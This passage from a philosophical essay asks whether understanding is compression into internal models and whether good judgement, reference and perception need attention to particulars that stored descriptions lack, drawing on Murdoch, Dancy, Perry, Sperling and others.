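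Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people have a concept of understanding at all. They answer that people constantly need to find robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones. A patient choosing a doctor can't watch her treat hundreds of difficult cases, but he can ask her to explain the diagnosis or to say what would happen if he stopped the tablets. Her answers give him some idea of how she would cope with a case she hasn't seen. Understanding is therefore a proxy for robust competence, and it helps people decide whom to trust and learn from. It is a proxy for only one kind of robust competence, since other kinds depend mainly on something else, as Achilles' competence in battle depended on his strength and reflexes.

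This social use, they argue, affects the form that understanding takes. Prediction alone would favour ever more complicated models, as long as the complications improved accuracy. Limited memory rules out the largest models, but a model can fit in someone's head without being elegant. Experts, however, have to show what they understand in a short conversation, and teachers have to pass it on to students. Both tasks favour a few principles that people can put into words. Queloz and Beckmann express the compromise as a search for the model $M$ that achieves

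$$\min_{M} \; L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

This is the two-part code again, but for future data and with $\lambda$ setting how much simplicity counts. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set $\lambda$ high, while an ethnographer studying what is specific to one culture may set it lower. Training a system for accuracy alone does not reward it for being explainable, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow.

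Queloz and Beckmann base the social explanation on examples and on the purpose of the concept, not on experiments, and the danger of overfitting might explain much of the human preference for simple laws. But if they are even partly right, what people can state is a poor guide to how much they have retained. When the nurse tells the doctor that her patient isn't himself today, her report is short because it has to fit into a phone call, and she may have noticed much more than she says.

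In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar position about AI, that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. In Freeborn's account, an agent understands a property of a system if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, and if it can derive predictions from that model. It also needs "bridge principles", which are stable links between the model and the system, such as the fixed steps that turn a photograph into numbers and the network's output into a label. A lookup table has no understanding in this sense, even when its answers are right, because it grows with every example and compresses nothing.

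Compression isn't enough for understanding, because a network can compress the wrong pattern. A network that recognises an object by its usual background has found a real regularity in its training photographs, but not one about the object. Freeborn's test is to change what shouldn't matter, such as the background or the lighting, and see whether the network's answers stay the same. He accepts that what shouldn't matter depends on one's interests, so his test, like a distortion measure, requires someone to decide beforehand what matters.

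Freeborn doesn't think memorising excludes understanding. He cites 2017 experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which neural networks memorised random labels perfectly, while networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were real. A system can therefore have the capacity to store particulars and still generalise, unlike Funes. Freeborn hypothesises that deep learning systems often do understand, but in a "fractured" way, through many locally reliable pieces instead of a few principles. He also says that his definition of understanding is deliberately thin and doesn't analyse the everyday concept. Compression is therefore necessary partly because of how he defines understanding, which leaves open whether understanding a friend requires it.

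### An assassination, a poem and a person

Wilkenfeld says that his six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he was late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long, though she has only one fact about one event and can't infer anything more from it. He says that his wife understands better, because she has sat through meetings herself and can work out what probably happened and how he felt.

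Wilkenfeld treats the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in the same way. He had forgotten who the archduke was but remembered that the killing started the First World War. He inferred that the victim was important and that the assassins were foreigners, and he counts both inferences as correct, since the archduke was heir to Austria-Hungary and a Bosnian Serb killed him. But Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia in 1908, so the assassin was one of its own subjects. Wilkenfeld allows that such inferences can go wrong, and this error matters because Austria-Hungary went on to hold Serbia, a foreign state, responsible for what its own subject had done. Queloz and Beckmann call historical understanding "schematic" because it relies on templates about political pressures and human motives that have only modest predictive power. A historian needs these templates, but to understand this assassination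 she must also know where it departed from them.

Wilkenfeld says that someone can understand the "Tomorrow, tomorrow" speech from *Macbeth* without having memorised it, by having a general sense of its purpose and the sort of language it is likely to use. They could then write a similar speech, but it is less clear that they would understand this one if they had no idea why it uses these words. The Substack essayist nabeelqu describes a professor who blanked out words in a stanza by Philip Larkin and claimed that no student had ever guessed "hothouse" or "uniquely". The surprising words in a good poem also fit, whereas random words would be even harder to guess but wouldn't improve it. In Shakespeare's Sonnet 15, which compares people to plants, "ingraft" in the last line echoes "grows" in the first, in both sound and meaning.

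A compressionist can point out that this fit is a pattern, so a reader who sees it has less to memorise. This argument works well for the sonnet but less well for "uniquely". Larkin's poem is about moments that won't come again. Suppose a reader who realises this gives the word a probability of one in 500 instead of one in 50,000. She saves under seven bits but still needs about nine to encode the word. The code gets shorter only if she can predict the word better, which is a different ability from seeing that it is right after reading it.

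A better reply for the compressionist is that compression doesn't require discarding details. A two-part code stores a model along with whatever the model fails to predict. A model can also be about one individual. On this view, the nurse noticed her patient's unusual behaviour because she had already compressed what she knew of his habits. Queloz and Beckmann similarly say that people with practical wisdom must draw on compressed versions of past situations, because their judgement carries over to new ones.

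This explains how she came to notice better than it explains what understanding him involves. Queloz and Beckmann measure the depth of understanding partly by the range of data a model covers, but we don't think less of someone's understanding of an old friend because it doesn't extend to strangers. The reply also treats everything the model fails to predict as a matter for memory, so a system could understand a person in the compressionist's sense and still lack something important about him.

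An example from Wilkenfeld shows how important the remainder can be. He says he could reconstruct far more of an unopened letter from his partner than of one from a stranger, because he understands how she thinks. But suppose the letter answers a marriage proposal, and he is 90% sure she will say yes. He will still want to open it, even though her answer carries less than half a bit of information on average.

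## Why do some philosophers hold that good judgement needs attention to particulars?

A philosophical tradition that goes back to Aristotle holds that practical and moral decisions often depend on details of the situation that general knowledge doesn't supply. On this view, someone can know every relevant generalisation and still decide badly because she hasn't seen what is going on in front of her. Similarly, a man who has proposed marriage by letter has to open the reply because he can't work out the answer from what he already knows.

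### Aristotle, Murdoch and Nussbaum

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that practical wisdom, the ability to decide well about how to act, must deal with particulars as well as universals, because people always act in particular circumstances. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, won't make anyone healthier. Someone who knows only that chicken is good for you will do better. He adds that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it requires experience of particular cases, which takes time to gain. He compares grasping a particular case to perceiving that a figure is a triangle, rather than to perceiving its colour.

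Aristotle's examples show that broad rules aren't enough, but not that what they leave out has no pattern. "Chicken is good for you" is still a generalisation, though a narrower one, and a learned model also depends on experience of many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls Aristotle the forefather of those who doubt that morality rests on principles, citing his remark in an earlier book that "judgment depends on perception". It adds that scholars disagree about whether he shared their view.

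Iris Murdoch, a philosopher and novelist, gave the tradition its best-known modern example in her essay "The Idea of Perfection". A mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but undignified, noisy and tiresomely juvenile. M behaves perfectly towards D throughout, and Murdoch suggests imagining that D has since emigrated or died, so that any change in M's opinion can't show in her behaviour. M then reminds herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous instead of undignified, and youthful instead of juvenile.

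M learns nothing new about D, but she dwells on different things she already knew and finds different words for them. Murdoch calls this effort attention, and regards it as moral work even though no action follows from it. The example is awkward for the idea that understanding is compression, because M's first summary of D was unjust even though it was short and may have predicted D's behaviour quite well. However, M is still summarising, since "spontaneous" is as general a word as "undignified". She has replaced a bad description with a better one by thinking about the individual it was supposed to fit. Murdoch also asks us to accept that M now sees D as she really is, while allowing that an onlooker might think M was deceiving herself. Murdoch doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether M's new view of D is more just or only kinder.

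In "The Discernment of Perception", Martha Nussbaum draws on Aristotle to argue that judgements about particular cases take priority over rules. On her view, rules summarise past good decisions, so a new decision can show that a rule needs changing. She gives several reasons why rules will always be incomplete. Doctors and navigators meet situations with features that nobody anticipated. The same feature can matter in one setting and not in another. And people value particular individuals and relationships, which others with all the same qualities could not replace.

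Nussbaum's reasons don't all pose the same problem for a learned model. Unanticipated features are a problem for anything trained on past cases, though they can become part of a pattern once they recur often enough. A feature whose importance depends on its setting may still vary in a fairly regular way. A friend is irreplaceable as a particular individual, which a more detailed description wouldn't capture. *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) lists Murdoch and Nussbaum among the philosophers who think that perceiving what is right doesn't essentially depend on rules, but neither needs to claim that moral situations have no patterns.

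### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy has defended moral particularism, the most radical version of this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, its strongest defensible form is that rational moral thought in no way depends on having a suitable set of principles, even if some principles happen to be true. Dancy's main argument relies on the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a feature that is a reason for something in one case can be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Holism requires only that such a contrasting case be possible for every reason, so it could be true even if a feature counted the same way in every case that actually arises.

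Suppose that something looks red to you. Normally this gives you a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. It is no longer a reason to believe that the thing is red, not even one that is outweighed.

Particularists think that moral reasons behave in the same way. Being considerate usually makes an action better, but it doesn't improve the act of wiping a torturer's brow while he works. Clinical judgement offers similar cases. A patient who doesn't complain is probably comfortable, but if he always grumbles about the tea when he is well, his silence is a reason to worry.

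"Looks red", "considerate" and "makes no complaints" are all features that recur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holism seems to need this, since a feature can't be a reason in one case and not in another unless it can appear in both. Holism is therefore about how repeatable features combine, and a combination can be very simple. In the drug example, let $a$ be $+1$ if the thing looks red and $-1$ if it looks blue, and let $d$ be $+1$ if you are sober and $-1$ if you are drugged. The thing's real colour, $c$, with $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, is then

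$$c = a \times d$$

A model that adds up features with fixed weights can't represent a feature that counts for an action in one case and against it in another, but any model that can multiply features can do so easily. One short formula can therefore describe the whole pattern, even though the feature's effect changes direction.

Defenders of moral principles, known as generalists, have made this point against Dancy. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that Kant himself accepted a variable reason. On their reading, he thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". But the formula for the drug follows from what the drug does to your eyesight, so it isn't an accident.

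Generalists can also build the context into the reason, so that "I promised" becomes "I promised, what I promised isn't immoral, and nobody forced me to promise". Dancy objects that the absence of force is an enabling condition, without which the promise wouldn't be a reason, and isn't itself a reason to keep the promise. This distinction matters less for predicting which actions people will call right than for explaining why an action is right, because a system that only has to predict can use the promise and the absence of force equally well as inputs.

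### If cases share no pattern, how does anyone learn?

Some particularists also claim that right actions have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, a view their opponents call shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) attack this view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They start from how people change their moral verdicts as they learn more facts. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she again thinks it was wrong. Particularists can accept all of this, but they have difficulty explaining how she learned to adjust her verdicts in this way.

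*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) reconstructs an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People have finite minds and learn a word like "right" from a finite number of examples, yet they can apply it to cases they have never met. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the examples and the new cases must have something in common that learners have picked up. This common element may be enormously complex, and it may be a list of alternatives, such as "A or B or C", instead of a single shared property. They make the same argument about the word "game", which Wittgenstein had used to show that a word can apply to things linked only by overlapping similarities.

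They add that people apply words to things because of how the things are, so someone who opposes contraception as unnatural has to explain why she doesn't object to spectacles, which are also unnatural. If right actions shared no pattern in their ordinary facts, it would be incredible that people could apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

A simple count shows how serious the objection is. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features are enough to describe any action, which gives about a million possible combinations, and that a learner has heard the correct verdict on a thousand of them. If the learner treats every way of sorting the remaining combinations into right and wrong as equally likely, then any new combination is right in exactly half of them, so the learner has learned nothing about it from the thousand examples. A neural network that has memorised random labels is in the same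 position. To learn anything about new combinations, a child or a machine has to favour some ways of sorting over others, and the correct way has to be among those it favours.

Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can learn moral concepts from instances without relying on the kinds of similarity that only a generalist accepts. He appealed to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's research on prototypes. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like rather than a property that all birds share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly compares moral concepts to the word "and", which does different jobs in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers handle all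 of these without a core meaning. In the same way, an experienced judge knows the sorts of difference that cruelty can make, and she can use past cases to see what might matter in a new case but not to establish what must matter.

These replies succeed against the claim that right actions must share a feature, but they don't rule out patterns in the broader sense that internal models rely on. If resembling a robin makes an animal more likely to be a bird, that is a regularity. A few prototypes and a measure of resemblance then make a compact model of birds. Tsu allows that right actions could share no feature and still show some order.

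Tsu also dismisses lists of alternatives as trivial. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry, and he says nobody would deny that all jade is one or the other. But "jadeite or nephrite" is an excellent pattern for a learner, because two entries cover every piece of jade. A list is useless to a learner only when nearly every new case needs a new entry, and the argument from learning gives good reason to think that "right" isn't like that. The problem is also not obviously special to morality. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors can explain why descriptive words seem unable to capture evaluative ones, without appealing to anything specific to evaluation.

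Another reply draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who thinks that what unites the actions may lie in the people who classify them. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, which people in China would regard as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they have in common, but still not see why they were acts of piety, because he doesn't share the way of life that gives the concept its point. McDowell may be right, but then the pattern is in the people rather than the actions. If competent people agree about new cases, their agreement is a regularity that a learner could pick up by modelling those people. The learner might then classify actions correctly without seeing the point of the concept.

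### Patterns too complex to state

Jay Garfield has found a weakness in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's position. If people with limited minds can learn the pattern behind a word, the pattern should be fairly short and clear, and someone should have written it down by now. Nobody has, even for "game". Grammar suggests a reply, since most people can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. A moral pattern might similarly guide people but be too complicated for anyone to put into words. Queloz and Beckmann's "opaque understanding" would be the machine equivalent.

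Richard Holton defends a position between the two camps. He thinks that a principle explains each moral truth but that no finite set of principles explains them all. He reads "Lying is wrong" as meaning that an action is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. McKeever and Ridge are closer to the generalists. They accept that reasons vary with context, but argue that practical wisdom is possible only if a finite number of considerations can count as reasons and a finite number of conditions can strengthen or cancel them. If they are right, a learner with enough examples could in principle master the whole pattern. If Holton is right, the learner will always face cases that its learning doesn't settle, and so will people.

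Dancy, a particularist, suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini tested this suggestion on a small network with 24 hidden units. He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267, each describing Jack or Jill killing someone or allowing someone to die, with various motives and consequences. The network receives each description one phrase at a time and outputs $+1$ for permissible or $-1$ for impermissible. Training went much better when he supplied a verdict on each partial description as well as on the complete case, and some networks could learn only this way.

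Guarini gave the network no information about which cases were similar, but when he plotted the activity of its hidden units, the permissible and impermissible cases fell into separate regions. One case, a killing to escape an imposed burden, lay in the impermissible region but could also be seen as closer to the permissible cases. An arrangement like this could explain how people find two actions similar even when they judge them differently.

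Guarini doesn't think the network supports Dancy. He thinks its behaviour is best described by contributory standards, under which a feature such as killing always counts in the same direction but not always by the same amount. In another paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he looks for standards that are "surveyable", or limited in length and complexity. We can conclude little about human morality from the result, because Guarini chose the cases and the network learned the verdicts it was given. If those verdicts had changed direction more often, a similar network might have learned to count the same feature for an act in some cases and against it in others.

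The network's vocabulary is a more serious limitation. Guarini's network can only receive information about two people, two kinds of action and a short list of motives and consequences, so someone has decided beforehand what could matter. Tsu's 2020 article gives the example of yellow shoelaces, which have no moral importance until you promise your girlfriend to wear them on a date. The network could not take the shoelaces into account even then, because it has no input for them.

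Tsu describes a man who is fully committed to keeping his promises but, after a long day, overlooks that his shoelaces aren't the colour he promised to wear. A generalist will say that the shoelaces matter here only because promises do, so an ordinary rule covers the case. Tsu replies that the man already had this rule, since he changes the laces as soon as his girlfriend reminds him, but failed to notice that it applied. A longer list of rules wouldn't have helped him. This is good evidence that judgement needs attention to detail as well as knowledge of patterns. But a mind or a machine could easily represent the detail he missed, the colour of his laces.

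### McGilchrist and the two hemispheres

Iain McGilchrist connects this kind of noticing with the anatomy of the brain. Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022) explains that he thinks both hemispheres are involved in almost everything but attend to the world differently. His theory differs from the popular one that the left side is logical and the right side creative. An animal has to concentrate on the food it is trying to catch while staying alert for predators. McGilchrist holds that the left hemisphere specialises in narrow attention to things already known to be important, and the right in broad attention to whatever might turn up. In a passage quoted by the writer Kenan Malik, he says the right is also more concerned with "the uniqueness and individuality of each existing thing or being".

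This combines a claim about attention with a claim about brain hemispheres, but the six-step argument depends only on the claim about attention. Murdoch's M looks at her daughter-in-law in both ways, and the example doesn't depend on where in her brain this happens.

There is good evidence that the brain's hemispheres differ. In *Split Brain, Split Views*, an exchange with Malik, McGilchrist cites differences in their size, shape, cell structure and chemistry, and in the effects of damage. Some patients who are paralysed on one side after an injury to the right hemisphere deny that anything is wrong, and may say that the useless arm belongs to the man in the next bed. Patients with left-hemisphere damage are usually well aware of their paralysis. McGilchrist also cites a study in which people filled in personality questionnaires about themselves while one hemisphere was inactive. They rated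 themselves much more favourably than their families and friends did when relying on the left hemisphere, and closer to how other people rated them when relying on the right.

These findings concern how well people know their own condition and character. They fit McGilchrist's view that the left hemisphere sticks to what it expects, but they don't test whether the right hemisphere responds to what is unique about a face or a situation while the left registers only its type. The denial of paralysis could also have a narrower explanation, such as damage to whatever keeps track of that side of the body.

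Malik accuses McGilchrist of cherry-picking his data, and quotes the philosopher Owen Flanagan's view that scientists don't understand hemispheric differences well enough to support such large claims. Malik also objects that only a whole person, not a hemisphere, can want power or be unaware of something. The physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis asks which hemisphere McGilchrist is using when he judges both. Tallis adds that such sweeping generalisations overlook the countless particulars of human life, even though McGilchrist himself defends attention to particulars.

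McGilchrist answers that he drew on about 2,500 papers over 20 years and put contrary findings in his notes. He compares his generalisations to the statement that Indonesia is warmer than Iceland, which is true and important even though the coldest place in Indonesia is colder than the warmest place in Iceland. He explains that when he says the left hemisphere likes something, he means that a person relying only on that hemisphere would like it. He adds that he needs both hemispheres to write a book, and that he objects to imbalance between them rather than to the left hemisphere itself.

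The shorthand seems harmless when McGilchrist is describing patients, and a few exceptions wouldn't refute a claim about averages. But meteorologists can measure temperature with thermometers, while the exchange offers no comparable measure of how much a hemisphere attends to uniqueness. Malik also raises an objection that McGilchrist's replies don't resolve. If people should attend more to context, they can try to do so without knowing anything about hemispheres, and they won't learn how by studying them.

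The neurology doesn't settle anything about AI either. Brosnahan, in *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence*, likens AI to an isolated left hemisphere and says the right hemisphere's contributions "cannot be modelled". But the right hemisphere is made of neurons too, and evidence that it attends differently from the left isn't evidence that nothing else could attend as it does.

McGilchrist's claim most relevant to the six-step argument is that the left hemisphere "re-presents" the world, as a map does, while the right is present in it. If this were literally true, noticing what is unique would be a way of thinking without representations. But the alertness he assigns to the right hemisphere can go wrong. When a bird mistakes a shadow for a hawk and flies off, it is in a state that stands for a hawk, is mistaken, and guides what the bird does. That state is a representation, even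 though the bird is reacting to something new and not consulting a map.

The nurse's unease about her patient could have been mistaken in the same way, if he had ignored the crossword only because he had slept badly. She had to look closely at him to feel uneasy, and no rule about the third day of antibiotics would have been enough. A critic could insist that the nurse herself, not some state inside her, would have been wrong. The importance of looking closely doesn't settle that question, which is about what thinking consists of.

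## What does perception give that a stored description lacks?

Suppose the nurse goes home and her replacement has only very good notes on the patient with pneumonia, which mention the cold tea, the folded newspaper and the restless hand. The new nurse still has to walk to the right bed. When she gets there, she will see more than the notes contain, and seeing it will feel like something to her. Longer notes could have given her more of the detail, but it is much less clear that they could have given her direct contact with the patient or the feeling of seeing.

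### Descriptions and duplicates

In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that a description alone can't guarantee that someone has picked out one particular thing. *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (Bayne, 2005) explains that two things could always fit the same description. *Transcendental response* (2022), a course handout on Strawson, uses the composer Gustav Mahler as an example. Someone may know that he wrote the Sixth Symphony, married Alma Mahler and died in 1911. Perhaps nobody else on Earth fits that description, but a distant part of the universe could contain another man who does, even if the description were a full biography.

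In practice, a longer description is much better at singling out one person. A yes-or-no question with even odds halves the number of people who fit, so 33 independent questions would cut eight billion people to about one. After 50, the chance that anyone else fits would be less than one in 100,000. But that chance never reaches zero, and each added detail might be wrong. Bayne notes that a fuller description runs a greater risk of fitting nothing. If each of 100 details in a patient's notes is 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

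Strawson's solution was to tie descriptions to things people can perceive and point at. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, someone can think about James I as the king who took the throne in 1603, because that date is a definite number of years before the present. A duplicate king on a distant planet would have taken a different throne, at some other distance from here. The thinker's own position rules him out, and that position isn't a further fact about either king.

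However, some descriptions, such as "the first dog born at sea", can fit only one thing. Strawson replied that someone who couldn't connect this dog with any known place or time would have only general probability as a reason to think it existed. This point about evidence doesn't show that the description fails to pick out a dog. His argument therefore works better as an explanation of how people know which thing they are talking about than as a proof that description could never be enough.

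Pointing, like description, can leave it unclear which thing is meant. In the handout's example, someone hears a badly garbled performance of the Sixth Symphony and says that Mahler wrote "that music". It isn't obvious whether the words refer to the symphony or to the noise in the room. Similarly, someone who points at the patient also points at his pyjamas. Picking out a thing through direct contact therefore seems to require some general idea of what sort of thing it is.

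### The shopper who was following himself

Even a description that fits only one person can leave out something its user needs. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell a shopper with a torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until Perry realized that he was the shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

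Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in this explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believes that he is John Perry, which brings "I" back in. The same is true of "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". He could also have been wrong that this description fit him, if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead, but he would still have been making a mess.

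His example of a lost hiker is closer to the dispute about internal models. The hiker wrote the guidebook to the wilderness where he is lost. He knows that the best way out from Gilmore Lake is the Mt. Tallac trail, but he can't tell whether the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake, so he doesn't move. His model of the wilderness may be excellent, but he can't use it until he connects it to what he sees. Two lost campers could agree with every sentence in the guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

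Philosophers call a thought singular when someone thinks about an individual through contact with it rather than through a description it happens to fit. Perry shows why the difference matters with an example in which Nixon will be the next president. Everyone believes that the next president will be the next president, but it doesn't follow that everyone believes Nixon will be, since some people may be convinced that he will lose.

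Perceptual contact doesn't solve the shopper's problem, though, because it can determine whom a belief is about without determining what the believer does next. Perry imagines mirrors at both ends of the aisle, in which he sees himself without realising it. He points at the man in the mirror and says, truly, "He is making a mess." This belief is about him, and he has it because he can see himself, but it would only make him push his cart faster.

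Perry therefore separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, and they all look in their own carts, but each has a belief about a different person. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) complains that readers took him to be proposing a special inner word for "now" or "I". He thinks perception doesn't need one. A man who sees a waiter put down a mug of beer learns that there is a mug in front of him, because seeing always provides information about the viewer's surroundings.

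Machines can meet this requirement too. Suppose someone copies a robot vacuum cleaner's floor plan and current position into a second robot, which is standing at the same spot in an identical flat upstairs. The two files match bit for bit, but one robot will clean the downstairs carpet and the other will clean the upstairs one. Nothing in the file determines which carpet it is about. Each robot's camera and wheels do that, by connecting it to one room. (Whether anything connects an LLM's words to particular things is a harder question.)

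### Pointing without describing

Experiments on vision suggest that people can keep track of individual objects without relying on what they look like. In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) had people follow several moving objects at once. *Target selection in Multiple Object Tracking* describes the usual form of the task. Some of a set of identical objects flash briefly to mark them as targets, then all the objects move unpredictably for 5 to 10 seconds, and the observer has to identify the targets. A description of a target's colour or shape doesn't help, because it fits every other object too.

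Observers might still rely on location by memorising where each target was, visiting the remembered positions one after another, and updating the list as they went. But while they attended to one target the others would move, and by the time attention returned to a remembered position, a different object might be nearest to it. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that a procedure like this would get at most about 40% right, whereas their participants got 87%.

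They explained the result with an earlier theory in which vision has a small number of indexes that stick to objects and follow several of them at once. An index is like a finger resting on something. It keeps track of which object is which, and other processes can use it to find the object's colour, but it doesn't contain a description of the object.

The 40% figure depends on how quickly attention can move. Later estimates don't rule out about 30 switches between targets a second, and at that speed visiting the targets in turn might work much better than Pylyshyn and Storm supposed. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, argue that tracking draws on a limited resource shared among the targets. So it isn't settled whether vision has the indexes Pylyshyn and Storm proposed. There is better evidence that people can follow which object is which while knowing little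 else about them. According to *Multiple object tracking*, an overview of this research, motion disrupts people's awareness of the objects' colours and shapes.

An index can also be wrong: if it shifts from a target to a neighbouring object, the observer will confidently choose the wrong one. This capacity for error makes an index a representation, so critics of internal models can cite it as an example of thought without description, but not of thought without representations.

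Perceptual contact thus identifies a particular individual in a way that extra detail doesn't. A crude system with a camera on the right bed could tell a patient from his exact duplicate, even though a system that stored all of the hospital's records couldn't.

### Finer than words

With fine detail, a longer description does help. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), distinguished two ways of carrying the same fact. A note that the newspaper is folded carries this fact in digital form, because it conveys nothing more specific about the newspaper. A photograph carries it in analogue form, because it also shows how the paper is folded and where it lies. (In Dretske's sense, then, an ordinary digital photograph is analogue, even though the camera stores it as 0s and 1s.)

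On Dretske's account, perception delivers a fact in analogue form, along with other detail. When someone thinks that a newspaper is folded, they extract that fact and drop the rest. Dretske didn't regard this as a defect. Any classifier, whether a person or a neural network, has to do the same, though it can also keep the detailed input.

Gareth Evans asked in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. It seems unlikely that they do, and if they don't, experience is more finely grained than the concepts people bring to it. John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade", and that this phrase expresses a concept as fine as the experience. He required only that the ability to recognise the shade last a little longer than the experience. For the finest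 differences, even this requirement is hard to meet, since people who can tell two paint samples apart side by side may be unable to say, once both are gone, which one a third sample matches.

McDowell's concept also depends on contact with the sample. If a decorator writes "that shade" in a notebook and someone repaints the wall, the phrase no longer identifies the shade, but a number still would. *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of colours that a computer encodes as three 8-bit numbers for red, green and blue. Not counting the program that reads the numbers, each colour takes at most 24 bits, enough to distinguish more than 16 million colours.

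A description of a shade can fit two walls without error, because both walls have that shade. Recording how a colour looks in its surroundings would take more numbers, but the same kind of description. Evans's question therefore shows that ordinary vocabulary is coarse, not that a stored record can't hold the detail or that a learned model has to lose it.

### Does experience hold more than people can report?

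In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling published experiments in which people saw an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to report all the letters, they could name only four or five, though they often said they had seen more. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone just after the letters vanished told them which row to report, and they could name about three of its four letters. They hadn't known which row it would be, so about nine of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded. When the tone came a second later, they did little better than when asked to report all the letters.

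The philosopher Ned Block uses results like this to argue that experience "overflows" what people can report. He thinks they consciously see most of the letters in detail, but can move only a few into working memory, the small store that holds whatever someone is currently thinking about, before the rest fade. The tone determines which letters they move. The obvious objection is that Sperling measured what information was available, which may not have been conscious. Perhaps people become conscious of the letters in a row only after the tone cues it.

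In 2016, Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher offered another explanation of why experience seems so rich. They argued that people see a few things in detail and the rest as summary statistics, such as the average size, colour or texture of a group. Someone in Sperling's experiment might be aware of four particular letters and a block of similar black shapes around them. The whole display would seem present because the summary covers all of it, but the summary would take few bits.

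If Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher are right, the visual system has already compressed much of a scene by the time anyone experiences it. A learned model that kept the gist would then resemble human experience more than critics of such models suppose. If Block is right, experience briefly contains unique detail that people can't hold on to. He would still need to say why the detail matters. Sperling's tone suggests an answer, since any of the letters might turn out to be the one the viewer needs, but a machine can also hold on to everything for a moment by making a short recording. (What people keep for years is a separate question.)

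### Measuring what gets lost

Ji and colleagues propose a way to express this disagreement in bits. They equate the richness of a type of experience, $S$, with its entropy, $H(S)$. This is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify which experience of that type someone is having. They equate ineffability, the difficulty of putting an experience into words, with the information that is still missing once someone has heard the person's report, $M$:

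$$H(S \mid M) = H(S) - I(S;M)$$

Here $I(S;M)$ is the information that the experience and the report share. Suppose someone experiences nine letters, each drawn at random from 20 consonants, and names four. Each letter carries about 4.3 bits, so the nine letters contain about 39 bits and the report conveys about 17. The remaining 22 bits are ineffable in this sense, but not mysterious. Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher would start with a smaller figure for richness.

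Ji and colleagues explain the loss by treating the brain's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The connections between neurons, along with any input, determine where the point moves next. The places where it tends to settle and stay are called attractors. They suit working memory because the activity continues after the input has gone. But every starting point in the region around an attractor, called its basin, leads to the same attractor. Once activity has settled, it carries no information about where in the basin it began.

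They illustrate this with a small artificial network that Sussillo and Barak trained in 2013. The network had to remember whether the last signal on each of three channels was $+1$ or $-1$. It learned eight attractors, one for each combination. Activity can reach an attractor by many different paths, but knowing which attractor it reached gives only three bits of information, enough to identify one of the eight.

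The details that a description loses may be unimportant. Ji and colleagues cite a study by Bathellier and colleagues, who recorded from the auditory cortex of mice and found that small groups of neurons switched between at most three response patterns. A simple classifier using only these patterns identified sounds with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% when it used the full activity. The detail missing from the patterns therefore added little to the classifier's ability to tell those sounds apart.

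A short label can bring back a great deal. Ji and colleagues suggest that a brain could store a person's name as a key that puts neural activity into the right basin of attraction, where the network's own dynamics restore the detailed pattern for the face. The name can be short because the connections between neurons hold the detail. By the same reasoning, a word may restore little of the pattern in a listener whose brain has different attractors. Ji and colleagues also prove a formal result linking dissimilarity between two minds to how ineffable one person's experience is to the other.

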